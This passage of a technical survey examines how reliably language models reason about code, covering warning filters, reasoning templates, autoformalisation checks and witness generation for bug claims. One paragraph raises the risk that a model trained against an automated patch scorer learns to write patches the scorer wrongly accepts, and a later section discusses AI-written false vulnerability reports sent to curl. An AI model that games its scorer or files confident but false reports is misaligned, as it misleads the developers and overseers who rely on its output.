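In IRIS's last step, the model reviews CodeQL's warnings and, unlike in the labelling step, can only remove them. If it keeps a false warning, developers are no worse off than they were without this step, but if it removes a correct one, it hides a bug that CodeQL had already found. ZeroFalse, which also uses a model to judge warnings, carries the same risk.

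The model may also be shown too little of the program. *vEcho* criticises IRIS for showing the model only the path that CodeQL reported. Code elsewhere in the program might make that path harmless, or reveal that a check on it doesn't work, but the model would not be shown that code.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about wrongly removed warnings. In the study, 14 models judged whether each of 500 C programs satisfied a stated property, such as never overflowing or always terminating. Half of the programs violated the property. The models had to make the same kind of decision as when reviewing warnings, though the task differs slightly.

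All 14 models were better at confirming that a property held than at detecting a violation. Each was right on more than 84% of the programs where the property held, but four found fewer than half of the violations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 98.3% of the programs without a violation and 92.0% of those with one.

Longer programs made violations harder to find. Claude Opus 4.7 found 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, found 90.0% in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in those of 101 to 200 lines. The test included only single-file programs of at most 400 lines.

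If 100 of 1,000 warnings were correct, a filter with Claude Opus 4.7's overall accuracy would discard 8 real bugs and keep about 15 false alarms, leaving developers roughly 107 warnings to read. That trade-off may be acceptable for an ordinary application but not for a medical device. The Mistral models in the test found 41% to 51% of violations, so a filter with their accuracy would discard about half of the real bugs.

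Bayer and colleagues used another language model to classify all 1,069 missed violations. In 44% of cases the model had overlooked the unusual input that triggers the bug. In 27% it had noticed the bug and then explained it away. One example was this loop, where x is an unsigned integer that starts at any positive value:

```c
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

If x starts at 1, subtracting 2 takes it below zero, and C wraps it around to 4,294,967,295. That number is odd, and subtracting 2 keeps it odd, so x never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrap-around but incorrectly concluded that x must eventually reach 0. A tool that relied on an argument like this to discard warnings would discard a correct one.

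Training can reduce this weakness. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 records of bugs found by Soteria, a symbolic execution tool. With this training and step-by-step reasoning, the share of violations it detected rose from 49.4% to 67.3%. Its accuracy on programs without a violation fell from 90.7% to 78.0%, because more of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. The original comparison of 14 models did not use step-by-step reasoning, so some of them might do better with it. However, DeepSeek R1, which has built-in reasoning, did little better than a sibling model that answered directly.

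### A template of evidence without a checker

A model is more likely to overlook something when it can go straight to a verdict. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) prompt the model to fill in a fixed template first, a method they call semi-formal reasoning. Their agent can search a repository and read its files but can't run its code or tests.

The main task is to decide whether two patches, alternative changes to the same program, would pass and fail the same tests. The template requires the agent to record:

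- what each patch changes and what the tests check;
- for each test, whether it passes with each patch, with a trace of the execution that leads to that result;
- a counterexample, if the patches behave differently;
- a conclusion that follows from the definition of equivalence.

In one case, two patches to Django, a Python web framework, were meant to print the last two digits of a year, such as 76 for the year 476. The first calls `format(476, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, while the second computes the remainder after dividing by 100. With an ordinary prompt, the agent treated `format` as Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. When it had to trace the call, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format` there. That function takes a date, so the first patch crashes when it passes a number.

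Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025, on three tasks. In one, fault localisation, the agent received a failing test and had to find the faulty lines. It succeeded if its first five guesses covered every place the real fix changed. Another task was answering questions about code, and two other models graded the answers against experts' marking guides.

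| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch equivalence, 170 difficult pairs | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Comparison with a correct patch, 200 random cases | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Comparison with a correct patch, 200 random cases | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Fault localisation, 43 bugs in smaller programs | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Fault localisation, 90 bugs | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
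| Fault localisation, 90 bugs | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |

The gains on patches are the most convincing, because both models got better at comparing a patch with a correct one and real test runs supplied the right answers. The evidence elsewhere is weaker. Out of 90 bugs, Opus improved by four, and Sonnet got slightly worse. The template also raised the agent's average number of steps on the difficult pairs from about 10 to 28.

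Most of the improvement on those pairs came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent patches, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on patches that behaved differently. Even with the template, the agent judged about one in six of the differing pairs equivalent, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm for someone deciding whether a new patch can replace a tested one.

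Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate, but their own error analysis contradicts their claim that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". The agent sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, and it guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from their names when it couldn't see the source. It also sometimes found a real difference between two patches but wrongly decided that no test would detect it, much like the models that explained bugs away in Bayer and colleagues' study. On one question about code, it carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had identified, so its detailed, confident answer was wrong.

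A verifier would reject a proof with a missing case, but the template only makes the gap easier for a human reader to spot. Ugare and Chandra present the template as easier to review than a full record of the agent's work. One proposed use is to score patches automatically while training other models, which would avoid having to run tests. There may then be no human reader, and a model in training could learn to write patches that the scoring model wrongly accepts.

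### Grading the evidence for each claim

Semi-formal reasoning still ends in a single verdict. Mitchell and Wang propose agentic interpretation, which keeps a separate record for each claim about the program. It attaches each claim to a point in the code or to a combination of components, and the model separately grades the evidence for and against the claim as absent, weak or strong.

The example is the payment handler described earlier, which depends on a parser and a signature library whose source code is unavailable. The goal is for the handler to either reject a request or process only fields that are signed, valid and safe. The model starts with no evidence on any of the seven claims and examines the components in turn.

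The parser's documentation describes robust error handling, which the model records as weak support for the parser's safety. The signature library's documentation strongly supports the claim that the library checks signatures correctly. But it doesn't mention whether the check covers everything the handler needs, and the model records this omission as weak evidence against the claim. The processing code is available, and it reads the amount, recipient and account without checking any of them, which is strong evidence against the claim that the processor validates its data. The model also confirms from the source code that a request with a bad signature is rejected.

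When the model considers the components together, it finds weak evidence that they fail to protect the payment, so it goes back to the two libraries to look for a specific kind of flaw. The processor checks nothing, so a flaw in the objects the parser builds would pass through it. The model searches for such a flaw and finds a security advisory for the exact version in use. An attacker can use a specially named field to add properties to the parsed object. The model also confirms that the signature check doesn't cover this. It counts both findings as strong evidence and uses them in its conclusion.

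| Claim | After the first pass (for / against) | At the end (for / against) |
|---|---|---|
| The parser is safe | weak / absent | weak / strong |
| The signature library checks signatures correctly | strong / absent | strong / absent |
| The signature check covers everything needed | absent / weak | absent / strong |
| The processor validates its data | absent / strong | absent / strong |
| The handler rejects bad signatures | strong / absent | strong / absent |
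| The components together protect the payment | absent / weak | absent / strong |
| The handler meets its goal | absent / weak | absent / strong |

The tool works through a *worklist* of program points still to examine. Whenever a grade changes, the tool puts the points that depend on it back on the list. New evidence can raise a grade but never lower it. Each of the seven claims has two grades, and each grade can rise at most twice, from absent to weak and from weak to strong, so there can be at most 28 changes in total. After the last change, the tool adds nothing to the list, so the analysis stops once it has examined the remaining points.

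This argument shows that the analysis finishes if the number of claims is limited and every call to the model ends, but not that any grade is right. In ordinary static analysis with a worklist, the order in which the tool examines the program affects its speed but not its result. Here the order can also affect the result, because the model's answer depends on what the analysis has already found.

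The rule that grades never fall also makes early mistakes permanent. If the model later discovered that the advisory applied to an older version of the parser, the strong evidence against the parser would remain. An early mistake in the claim's favor would also remain, although later evidence against the claim could at least appear beside it. Mitchell and Wang suggest allowing a fixed number of downward corrections, or finishing one round of analysis and resetting the doubtful grades before the next. Either change needs its own limit to ensure that the analysis stops.

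The proposed design also records where evidence comes from. The lowest level is the model's unsupported opinion. Above it are evidence from a specific document, evidence confirmed to apply to this program, agreement between independent sources, and finally a check by a tool, a person or inspection of the source code. The design keeps a separate grade for each level of trust, so that strong evidence from the model's opinion and weak evidence from a tool do not combine into "strong, checked by a tool". In that case, a user who wants only checked evidence would see "weak", while a user who accepts the model's opinion would see "strong".

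This is still only a design, and a working system could fail in ways the invented example doesn't reveal. A model that consistently misjudges evidence would produce a record that looks orderly but contains wrong grades. Still, a verifier could do little with the same payment handler. Without the libraries' source code, it would need a specification of each library, which somebody would have to write from the same documentation the model reads. The advisory is an English description of a flaw in one version, and it may appear months after the developers finished their analysis. Ugare and Chandra make a related argument that whole repositories often mix so many languages and frameworks that translating them all into logic is impractical.

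The choice can differ from claim to claim. The processor's missing checks are visible in its source code, so a conventional analyser could establish that they are missing, while the model handles the advisory. Mitchell and Wang suggest using formal tools wherever they apply, but they have not yet worked out how to combine a proved fact and a graded opinion in one conclusion.

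## What natural language leaves uncertain between code and logic

Before a solver can use an English summary of code, a person or, often, a language model must translate it into logic. The solver can't check whether the resulting formula captures what the writer meant by a phrase such as "returns the midpoint".

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' own answers to reasoning problems with the answers that the solver Z3 derived from the models' formalisations. On ProofWriter, a set of problems that state every rule in short, plain sentences, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 94.2% with the solver. On FOLIO, whose problems use more natural English, it fell from 94.5% to 50.0%. Z3's logic is equally reliable on both sets, so the loss on FOLIO must come from o3-mini's formalisations.

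### Four ways a summary can fail

Each summary in this table sounds like a fair description of the Python beside it, but could mislead a reader.

| Problem | Code | Summary | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | `workers = [Worker(Lock()) for _ in range(8)]` | "Every worker has a lock" | It could mean one lock each or one lock that all eight share |
| Omission | `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | "Returns the average of the list" | An empty list causes an error |
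| Overstatement | `return "@" in s` | "Checks that s is a valid email address" | The text "@@" passes |
| Reliance on convention | `return round(x)` | "Rounds x to the nearest whole number" | Python rounds 2.5 to 2, but many people expect 3 |

The first summary has two translations into logic:

- ∀w ∃l has(w, l): for every worker there is a lock that the worker has.
- ∃l ∀w has(w, l): there is a lock that every worker has.

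The code makes the first formula true and the second false. If all eight workers shared a lock, only one could hold it at a time, so a developer who assumed the second reading might wrongly conclude that two workers can never write to a file at once. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) discusses the same ambiguity in "Every student read a book" and cites an audit of collections of formalised sentences in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

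If a summary overstates what the code does, a verifier that still has the code can refute the formula derived from the summary. A verifier that checks for run-time errors can also find that a function computing an average fails on an empty list. But tools often use a summary to avoid analysing the code again, and then they have no code to check it against. Ambiguity and convention are harder, because a sentence can be true in the sense the writer meant but false as the reader understands it.

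The same problems arise when the English is a request for code that doesn't exist yet, and then the only standard is what the user meant.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an answer about a large program rests on 20 summaries, each with a 0.97 probability of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

An error rate of 3% per summary therefore leaves the whole set little better than a coin toss.

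Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model usually writes all the summaries, and a misleading name or an unfamiliar library can cause it to make the same mistake in many places. The chance that all 20 summaries are right can be anywhere from 40% to 97%. It is 97% if the errors always occur together, and 40% if no two ever do, because the 20 chances of 3% then add up to a 60% chance of an error.

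Clustered errors raise the probability of a fully correct set above 0.54, but they also make cross-checking less useful. Two summaries of the same function would both be wrong 0.09% of the time if their errors were independent, but 3% of the time if they always failed together, in which case the second summary would add nothing.

Errors can also spread. If the model misdescribes a helper function and then uses that description to summarise ten functions that call it, all ten summaries may be wrong. A 97% accuracy measured on separate functions would then overstate the model's reliability. But some errors don't affect the final answer. The 0.54 is best treated as an illustration of the risk in long chains of summaries, not as an estimate for any particular system.

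### Comparing several formalisations

One way to look for errors is to formalise the same sentence more than once and compare the results. Given two formulas φ and ψ, a solver checks whether any situation satisfies

¬(φ ↔ ψ)

that is, whether one formula can be true while the other is false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent, however differently they are written. Otherwise the solver returns an example. For the two readings of "every worker has a lock", it could return two workers who each have a different lock.

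*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies a version of this check to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English, and then formalises the new English. Z3 compares the two formulas. If they differ, a model tries to identify which of the three translations went wrong and repairs only that one.

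With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the solver's check was informative. When a separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation, the rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the first translation turns "every" into "some". If the model then translates that formula accurately into English and back, the wrong formula returns unchanged and passes. This may be more likely with better models, because they are less likely to alter the formula's meaning in the last two steps.

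Clark and Katz found that checking a formula by translating it into English and back can miss most errors. They changed one detail in each of thousands of correct formulas, for example by reversing an implication, and then had small language models, with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, translate the altered formulas both ways. The check rejected only 22% of the wrong formulas on the ProofWriter dataset and 16% on PrOntoQA. On a set of longer sentences, it rejected 98.8% of the wrong formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones. Larger models might do better on long sentences.

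Formalising the original sentence afresh each time keeps an error in one formula from carrying over to the next. Ganguly and colleagues tested whether variation among such attempts predicts a wrong answer. They measured variation in the formulas' grammatical structure and, separately, in the answers Z3 derived from them. They scored each measure by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more variation than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

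On ProofWriter, one measure of structural variation scored 0.93 for o3-mini but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Variation in Z3's answers scored between 0.62 and 0.74 across four combinations of model and problem set. The 0.93 deserves little weight because all the structural scores in that test are multiples of 1/186, the pattern a single wrong answer among 94 would produce. Structural variation also counts harmless differences, such as the one between `x > 3` and `3 < x`, which a solver would treat as equivalent.

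None of these methods detects a mistake that the model makes every time. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give an example from Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from a central one called the controller. They asked six models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", meaning between two places on the remote computer. Every program the six models wrote copied the file from the controller instead. Comparing the programs would have shown complete agreement on a reading the user didn't intend.

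A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different kind of source. Clark and Katz's tool, FOL-Proof, uses a hand-written grammar of English to list the possible readings of a sentence. It accepts the model's formula if Z3 shows that the formula is equivalent to one of these readings, rejects it only after comparing it with every reading the tool can handle, and abstains if the search is incomplete. FOL-Proof rejected all the altered formulas in the tests above. It accepted 77.8% of ProofWriter's own reference translations and abstained on the rest.

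The grammar can still allow a reading that nobody would intend. In five cases FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as the meaning of "some A is not P". The benchmark sentences are also much simpler than typical code comments, and Clark and Katz had to set up separate translation rules for each benchmark.

### Testing a formalisation on examples

People often check a general rule by trying it on a specific case. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, IJCAI 2025) introduces Semantic Self-Verification, a method that automates this kind of check.

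One of their examples is a puzzle about repair technicians, which includes the rule that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. Suppose the model formalises it as

∃m ¬(stacy(m) ∧ yolanda(m))

This says only that there is *some* type of machine that they don't both repair. The method then takes three steps:

1. The model writes one example that obeys the English rule and one that breaks it. Here, Stacy repairing radios and Yolanda repairing televisions obeys the rule, while both repairing televisions breaks it.
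2. The model translates both examples into logic.
3. Z3 checks that the formula allows the first example and rules out the second.

The formula above fails because it allows both technicians to repair televisions as long as there is some other type they don't both repair. Replacing ∃ with ∀ fixes it. If a check fails, the model can use the failed example to correct the formula. The method marks an answer as verified only when every rule in the problem passes.

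With GPT-4, the share of answers the method verified ranged from 21.7% on law school admission test questions to 75.2% on ProofWriter. Between 94% and 100% of the verified answers matched the published solutions, depending on the problem set. Raza and Milic-Frayling examined the mismatches and concluded that the published solutions were wrong in every case, which raises the method's precision to 100%. For the law school questions, they confirmed their corrections against the original exam answers. But the method verified only about 50 law school answers, and 50 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

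Some errors went undetected with the weaker GPT-3.5. It formalised "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" as the same property, and neither example distinguished them. In another case it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the example, so the two agreed. Raza and Milic-Frayling suggest generating more examples for each rule. That would help in Gary's case, but in Fiona's only if the model translated at least one new example correctly.

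The method also misses any case the model doesn't try. For "returns the average of the list", the model might try the list [2, 4] with the results 3 and 5. A formula for the average would correctly allow 3 and rule out 5, but the empty list would go untested.

### Rebuilding the code from its description

A more direct way to test a summary of existing code is to hide the code, have a model rebuild it from the summary alone, and compare the two programs. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole repositories with a system called PROOF.

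PROOF reduces omissions by making the model fill in six fields for every function: its purpose, its inputs and outputs, general properties such as whether it has side effects, the functions it calls, the data it reads or changes, and the errors it can raise. A model then rebuilds the repository without seeing the source, and PROOF runs the original tests on the result. The score is the share of tests passed by the original code that the rebuilt code also passes. When tests fail, PROOF repairs the code and updates the description.

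| Repository | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 84.9% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 83.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Pytest | 0% | 91.2% | 96.8% |

The first attempt is the clearest measure of the original description, because later rounds also use information from failed tests. But a low score doesn't always mean the description is bad. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0% for Pytest to faults in how the parts fit together, which made almost every test fail. Scores also depend on the model, and the first attempt at Seaborn scored 83.5% with Claude 5 Sonnet but 55.7% with GPT-5.5.

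A high score doesn't show that the description is complete, either. Given only "returns the average of the list", a model would probably write `sum(xs) / len(xs)`, because that is the usual way. The rebuilt code would match the original even on an empty list, which the description doesn't cover. Similarly, "returns the midpoint" would probably reproduce Bloch's overflow bug. The model may also remember the source code of popular projects such as Flask. But memory can't explain the whole result, since descriptions from three other tools led to much lower scores, between 0% and 30%, on the first attempt at Seaborn.

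Zhang and colleagues write that PROOF "proves semantic equivalence", but they explain that the tests cover only a finite sample of possible inputs.

### Asking the user to confirm a formal query

Only the user can say which reading of an ambiguous request is the right one. Most users can't check a logical formula, so Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language that reads almost like English. Their system, Astrogator, checks Ansible programs against queries in this language. The request "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt" becomes:

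```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word `remote` shows which computer was chosen, so the user can correct the choice. Astrogator handles conventions with a hand-built list of facts. For example, a user can write `install numpy` without knowing that the package is called `python3-numpy` on Debian.

Astrogator then determines the changes a program would make and compares them with those the query requires. It also lists what the program does or assumes beyond the query, such as the existence of a particular user account. In the proposed system, the user would confirm both the query and this list.

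Councilman and colleagues tested the Astrogator verifier on 1,260 programs that six models wrote for 21 tasks. By their tests, 334 programs were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of these (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect programs (92%). About one in five of the 347 programs it accepted was therefore incorrect.

Most of those errors came from one task, copying a file on the remote computer. None of the 60 programs for it was correct, but Astrogator accepted 49. Many copied the file from the controller, which gives the right result if the controller has an identical file in the same place. Astrogator listed this assumption, but the experiment accepted programs without showing anyone the list. Across all tasks, 61 of the 70 wrongly accepted programs depended on unmet assumptions of this kind, so a user who read the lists could have caught many of them.

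Another seven errors show that a formal query can also be incomplete. One task was to create a file if it did not already exist. An English speaker would assume that an existing file should be left alone, but the query didn't include that requirement, so Astrogator accepted programs that overwrote the file every time.

The researchers wrote all the queries themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could write them reliably or whether ordinary users would notice a wrong one.

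### When the translation fails

A system also needs a rule for cases it can't translate into logic, as patch-presence testing shows. Companies often ship software containing compiled open-source libraries. When developers fix a vulnerability in a library, a security team may need to know whether a shipped copy contains the fix. The team can decompile the program into rough C, but the result looks very different from the original source.

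For example, a 2013 fix to the encryption library OpenSSL changed a test from "the version is at least 0x303" to "the version equals 0x303". In the decompiled code, the fixed test appears as:

```c
**(_DWORD **)(a1 + 8) ^ 771
```

0x303 is 771 in decimal, and `^` gives zero only when its two sides are equal. C treats zero as false, so this is the new test with its branches swapped.

*Lares* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to find the lines affected by a fix. The tool tries to turn those lines into equations so that Z3 can determine whether they match the old source or the new. If this fails, the language model decides.

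A later study by some of the same researchers, *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that Lares had produced usable formulas for only 897 of 4,480 test cases (20%), and for 12% of the OpenSSL cases. The model's output decided all the other cases.

Falling back from a solver to a model's guess misleads users who can't tell when it happened. The verdict "patched" looks the same in both cases, and a user who knows that the tool includes a solver may trust both equally. The output of Lares contains either the equations or the model's reasoning, so users can tell which method was used if they read more than the verdict.

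In the FOL-Proof experiments, Clark and Katz answered 25.5% of ProofWriter questions, all correctly, when they required the tool to have certified every sentence involved. When they used unverified translations to fill the gaps, they answered about 90% of the questions, and 88% of those answers were correct. The additional answers were therefore only about 83% accurate. They may still be useful, but a user needs to know which answers depend on unverified translations.

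The 2026 study introduces SyLares, a successor to Lares in which Z3, rather than the model, always gives the verdict. The model helps translate the source and the decompiled code into formulas, and it matches variables that have different names in the two versions. If Z3 reports a syntax or type error, the model corrects the formula and tries again. SyLares produced formulas that Z3 could process for all 4,480 cases.

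This removes the fallback, but the verdict still depends on the model's translation. In the main comparison, recall rose from 0.83 with Lares to 0.84 with SyLares, and precision from 0.72 to 0.82. So 18% of the functions that SyLares declared patched were still vulnerable, even though a solver had checked every one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model can hallucinate a formula that doesn't match the code. Experts who reviewed the failures attributed about 20% of them to hallucination, down from 50% with Lares. Other failures occurred because the patched lines also appeared elsewhere in the vulnerable function.

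When Lares failed to produce an equation, the failure at least showed that the solver had not checked the case. SyLares returns a solver's verdict on every case, even when the formula is wrong. It could compare several translations and abstain when they disagree, but the published version always answers "patched" or "vulnerable".

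## Conclusions about code the model has only partly seen

Even a perfect translation into logic can give a wrong answer about a program if it covers only part of the code. A large codebase doesn't fit in a prompt, so a language model usually reads one function and a little of the code around it, and has to assume something about the rest.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, give a small example in C, shown here with one variable renamed:

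```c
int f(struct S *s) {
    int *saved = s->a;
    memset(s, 0, sizeof(*s));
    return saved[0];
}
```

The function saves the location of the numbers in field `a`, fills the structure `s` with zeros, and returns the first number at the saved location. Whether it always returns 0 depends on the definition of `struct S`, which is missing.

If the definition is `struct S { int a[3]; };`, the numbers are stored inside the structure. `memset` overwrites them, so the function returns 0. If the definition is `struct S { int *a; };`, the structure contains only the address of numbers stored elsewhere. `memset` erases that address, but `saved` still holds a copy of it and the numbers don't change, so the function returns the original first number.

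A coding agent that can search the repository would quickly find this definition. But Liu and colleagues argue that the code it fetches usually depends on other functions, libraries and an operating system that the model hasn't read either. They also cite evidence that too much irrelevant code makes a model's answers worse. At some point the agent has to stop searching and make assumptions about the code it hasn't read.

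### What a claim about a fragment means

A *completion* of a fragment is a program text that contains the fragment unchanged and fills in what is missing, such as types, functions and a starting point. A *completion model* is the set of completions that someone is willing to consider, which Liu and colleagues call *admissible* completions. "Model" here does not mean a language model. The set might contain every completion that compiles or, more strictly, only those in which every function behaves as documented.

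A claim about a fragment can then have two meanings. Let M(f) be the completion model for a fragment f, and let C ⊨ Q mean that the claim Q is true of the complete program C. The existential reading is

M(f) ⊨∃ Q if and only if C ⊨ Q for some C in M(f) ∩ dom(Q)

and the universal reading is

M(f) ⊨∀ Q if and only if C ⊨ Q for every C in M(f) ∩ dom(Q)

Here dom(Q) is the set of programs for which the claim makes sense. For a claim about a crash, these are the programs that compile and run.

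"There is a bug" is normally an existential claim, so it is true if even one admissible completion fails, while "this is safe" is a universal claim and is true only if none fails. If both definitions of `struct S` are admissible, "f can return something other than 0" is true and "f always returns 0" is false.

Allowing more completions therefore makes bugs easier to find and safety harder to establish. If any completion that compiles is allowed, almost any function that calls unseen code has a bug, because the unseen code could do anything. If the assumptions contradict each other, no program satisfies them, and every safety claim is true because no counterexample can exist. CBMC's "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" was similarly empty for a function that had no assertions to check.

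### A rejected report about curl

The choice of completions decided a real dispute over curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024) is a security report that appears to be AI-written. It concerns this code, shown here without most of its error handling:

```c
unsigned char rand[16];
char *randstr;
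size_t randlen;
char keyval[40];

Curl_rand(data, rand, sizeof(rand));
Curl_base64_encode(rand, sizeof(rand), &randstr, &randlen);
if (randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
    return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

The code generates 16 random bytes, encodes them as text, and uses `strcpy` to copy the text into `keyval`, which has room for 40 bytes. `strcpy` copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, and never checks whether the destination is large enough. According to the report, a long enough value would overflow `keyval` and might let an attacker run their own code.

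Suppose first that the unseen encoder behaves as its name and arguments suggest, so that it returns text ending with a zero byte and `randlen` is the length of that text. After the `if` statement, `randlen` is at most 39, so `strcpy` writes at most 39 characters and the zero byte, which just fit. No admissible completion overflows, so the report is wrong.

Now suppose anything that compiles is admissible. Liu and colleagues describe an encoder that returns 40 characters with no zero byte at the end but gives their length as 20. Since 20 is less than 40, the program passes the length check. `strcpy` then runs past the end of `keyval`, so the report is right.

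A sensible programmer would not write that encoder. When Liu and colleagues showed it to GPT-5, the model rejected it as inconsistent with how such a function normally behaves. The overflow is impossible in curl itself because Base64 encoding turns each group of three bytes into four characters and rounds up, so 16 bytes always produce 24 characters. The report's steps for reproducing the bug include providing an encoded value larger than the buffer, but curl generates that value itself, and its size is fixed.

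Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the episode in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The report, which arrived on 28 December 2023, was well written and proposed a fix. Within 19 minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the reported overflow. After several rounds of questions, he closed the report that afternoon.

Liu and colleagues argue that whether many such reports are correct depends on the assumptions. This is a fair account of the fragment, but the report was about curl, and anyone could read curl's encoder. A completion model helps identify the source of the disagreement, but it doesn't make the report useful to curl's developers.

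The argument that the copy is safe depends on code elsewhere, which can change. Another user, aybanda (2025), reported the same `strcpy` call as an overflow nearly two years later. In December 2025, curl banned `strcpy`. *no strcpy either* (2025) explains that a length check and the copy it protects can become separated as different people edit a program over decades. Curl's replacement function takes the sizes of both the destination and the source, and checks them immediately before copying.

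With the replacement, the strange encoder can't overflow `keyval`, whatever length it gives. But if a different bad encoder returned a 10-byte block and gave the length as 30, the function would read past the end of the block. The function still depends on other assumptions about unseen code.

### Wrong assumptions, wrong reasoning and failed recovery

People often call any false answer from a model a hallucination. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

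The model may make wrong assumptions about the missing code. Curl's `storebuffer` function writes one character to a buffer and moves to the next position without checking for space. An AI-written report called this an overflow, but the developers rejected it because callers must make sure there is room first. A model might also wrongly call a memory-copying function safe because it assumes that the source and destination never overlap, when the developer meant to allow overlap. It can also misread the question and look for one version of the missing code that would make the program safe, when the user wanted to know whether every version would. More context or a clearer prompt can fix these problems.

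The model may instead reason badly from good assumptions. It might correctly assume that `randlen` is the length of the string and still report an overflow after the length check. More context would not help, because the model already has the necessary information. The remedy is a better model or an independent check. In Bayer and colleagues' study, Mistral Large 3 made this kind of mistake when it concluded that repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number would reach 0.

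Finally, an attempt to reconstruct the completion behind a correct answer may fail, for example because the search runs out of time or the model writes a program that doesn't compile. Liu and colleagues call this a recovery error. It shows a weakness in the search and doesn't settle whether the original answer was justified.

### Building a program around the claim

An existential claim can be supported with a *witness*. For a bug in a fragment, the witness consists of a completion and an input that triggers the bug when the completion runs. The completion must also be admissible. Liu and colleagues built WitGen, an add-on for coding agents, to produce such witnesses:

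1. The model receives a function and a claim about it, such as "this call overflows the buffer".
2. It writes the smallest surrounding program that it considers plausible, along with an input.
3. A compiler builds the program, and WitGen runs it on the input.
4. An assertion, or a tool such as AddressSanitizer, determines whether the claimed failure happens. AddressSanitizer watches a running program for invalid uses of memory.
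5. If the failure doesn't happen, the model revises the program and tries again.

For `storebuffer`, WitGen can produce a program that allocates a one-byte buffer and calls the function twice. AddressSanitizer detects an overflow on the second call. The overflow is real, but curl never uses the function that way.

Liu and colleagues tested WitGen with GPT-5.4 and allowed three rounds per claim. They used 50 published vulnerabilities, 12 AI-written reports that curl had rejected, and 30 claims that an assertion in a short program could fail. The assertion claims came from the evaluation of AutoBug, the tool that has a model judge one path at a time. If WitGen found a witness for a claim already known to be false, they counted the witness as unrealistic.

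| Claims | Total | Realistic witness | Unrealistic witness | No witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| True assertion failures | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected curl reports | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| False assertion failures | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The distinction between realistic and unrealistic witnesses comes from the known answers. A user without those answers would see only that WitGen had found a witness, which it did for 58 of the 65 true claims and 11 of the 27 false ones.

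False witnesses matter more when most reports are false. If 15 of 100 reports are real, then at the rates in the table for published vulnerabilities and rejected curl reports, about 13 real reports and 28 false ones would come with a witness. Someone would still have to read each witness and decide whether its assumptions are reasonable. That may be easier than judging the original report, because the assumptions are now written as code.

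The sample of curl reports is small and selective. Liu and colleagues started with 49 reports from the curl developers' list of bad AI submissions. They left out reports that identified no bug, gave no specific location, or described code that doesn't exist. They therefore tested WitGen on the more plausible false reports, and a simpler filter could have caught many of the rest.

### What the model may assume

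Liu and colleagues also ran WitGen on the false claims with looser and tighter assumptions. The table shows how often it found a witness.

| What the model could assume | Rejected curl reports | False assertion failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that compiles | 10 of 12 | 9 of 15 |
| What it considers plausible | 4 of 12 | 7 of 15 |
| What it considers plausible, with extra context | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 |

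The WebSocket report had a witness only when any code that compiled was allowed. GPT-5.4's plausibility judgments ruled out most of the bad witnesses for curl but few of those for the assertions.

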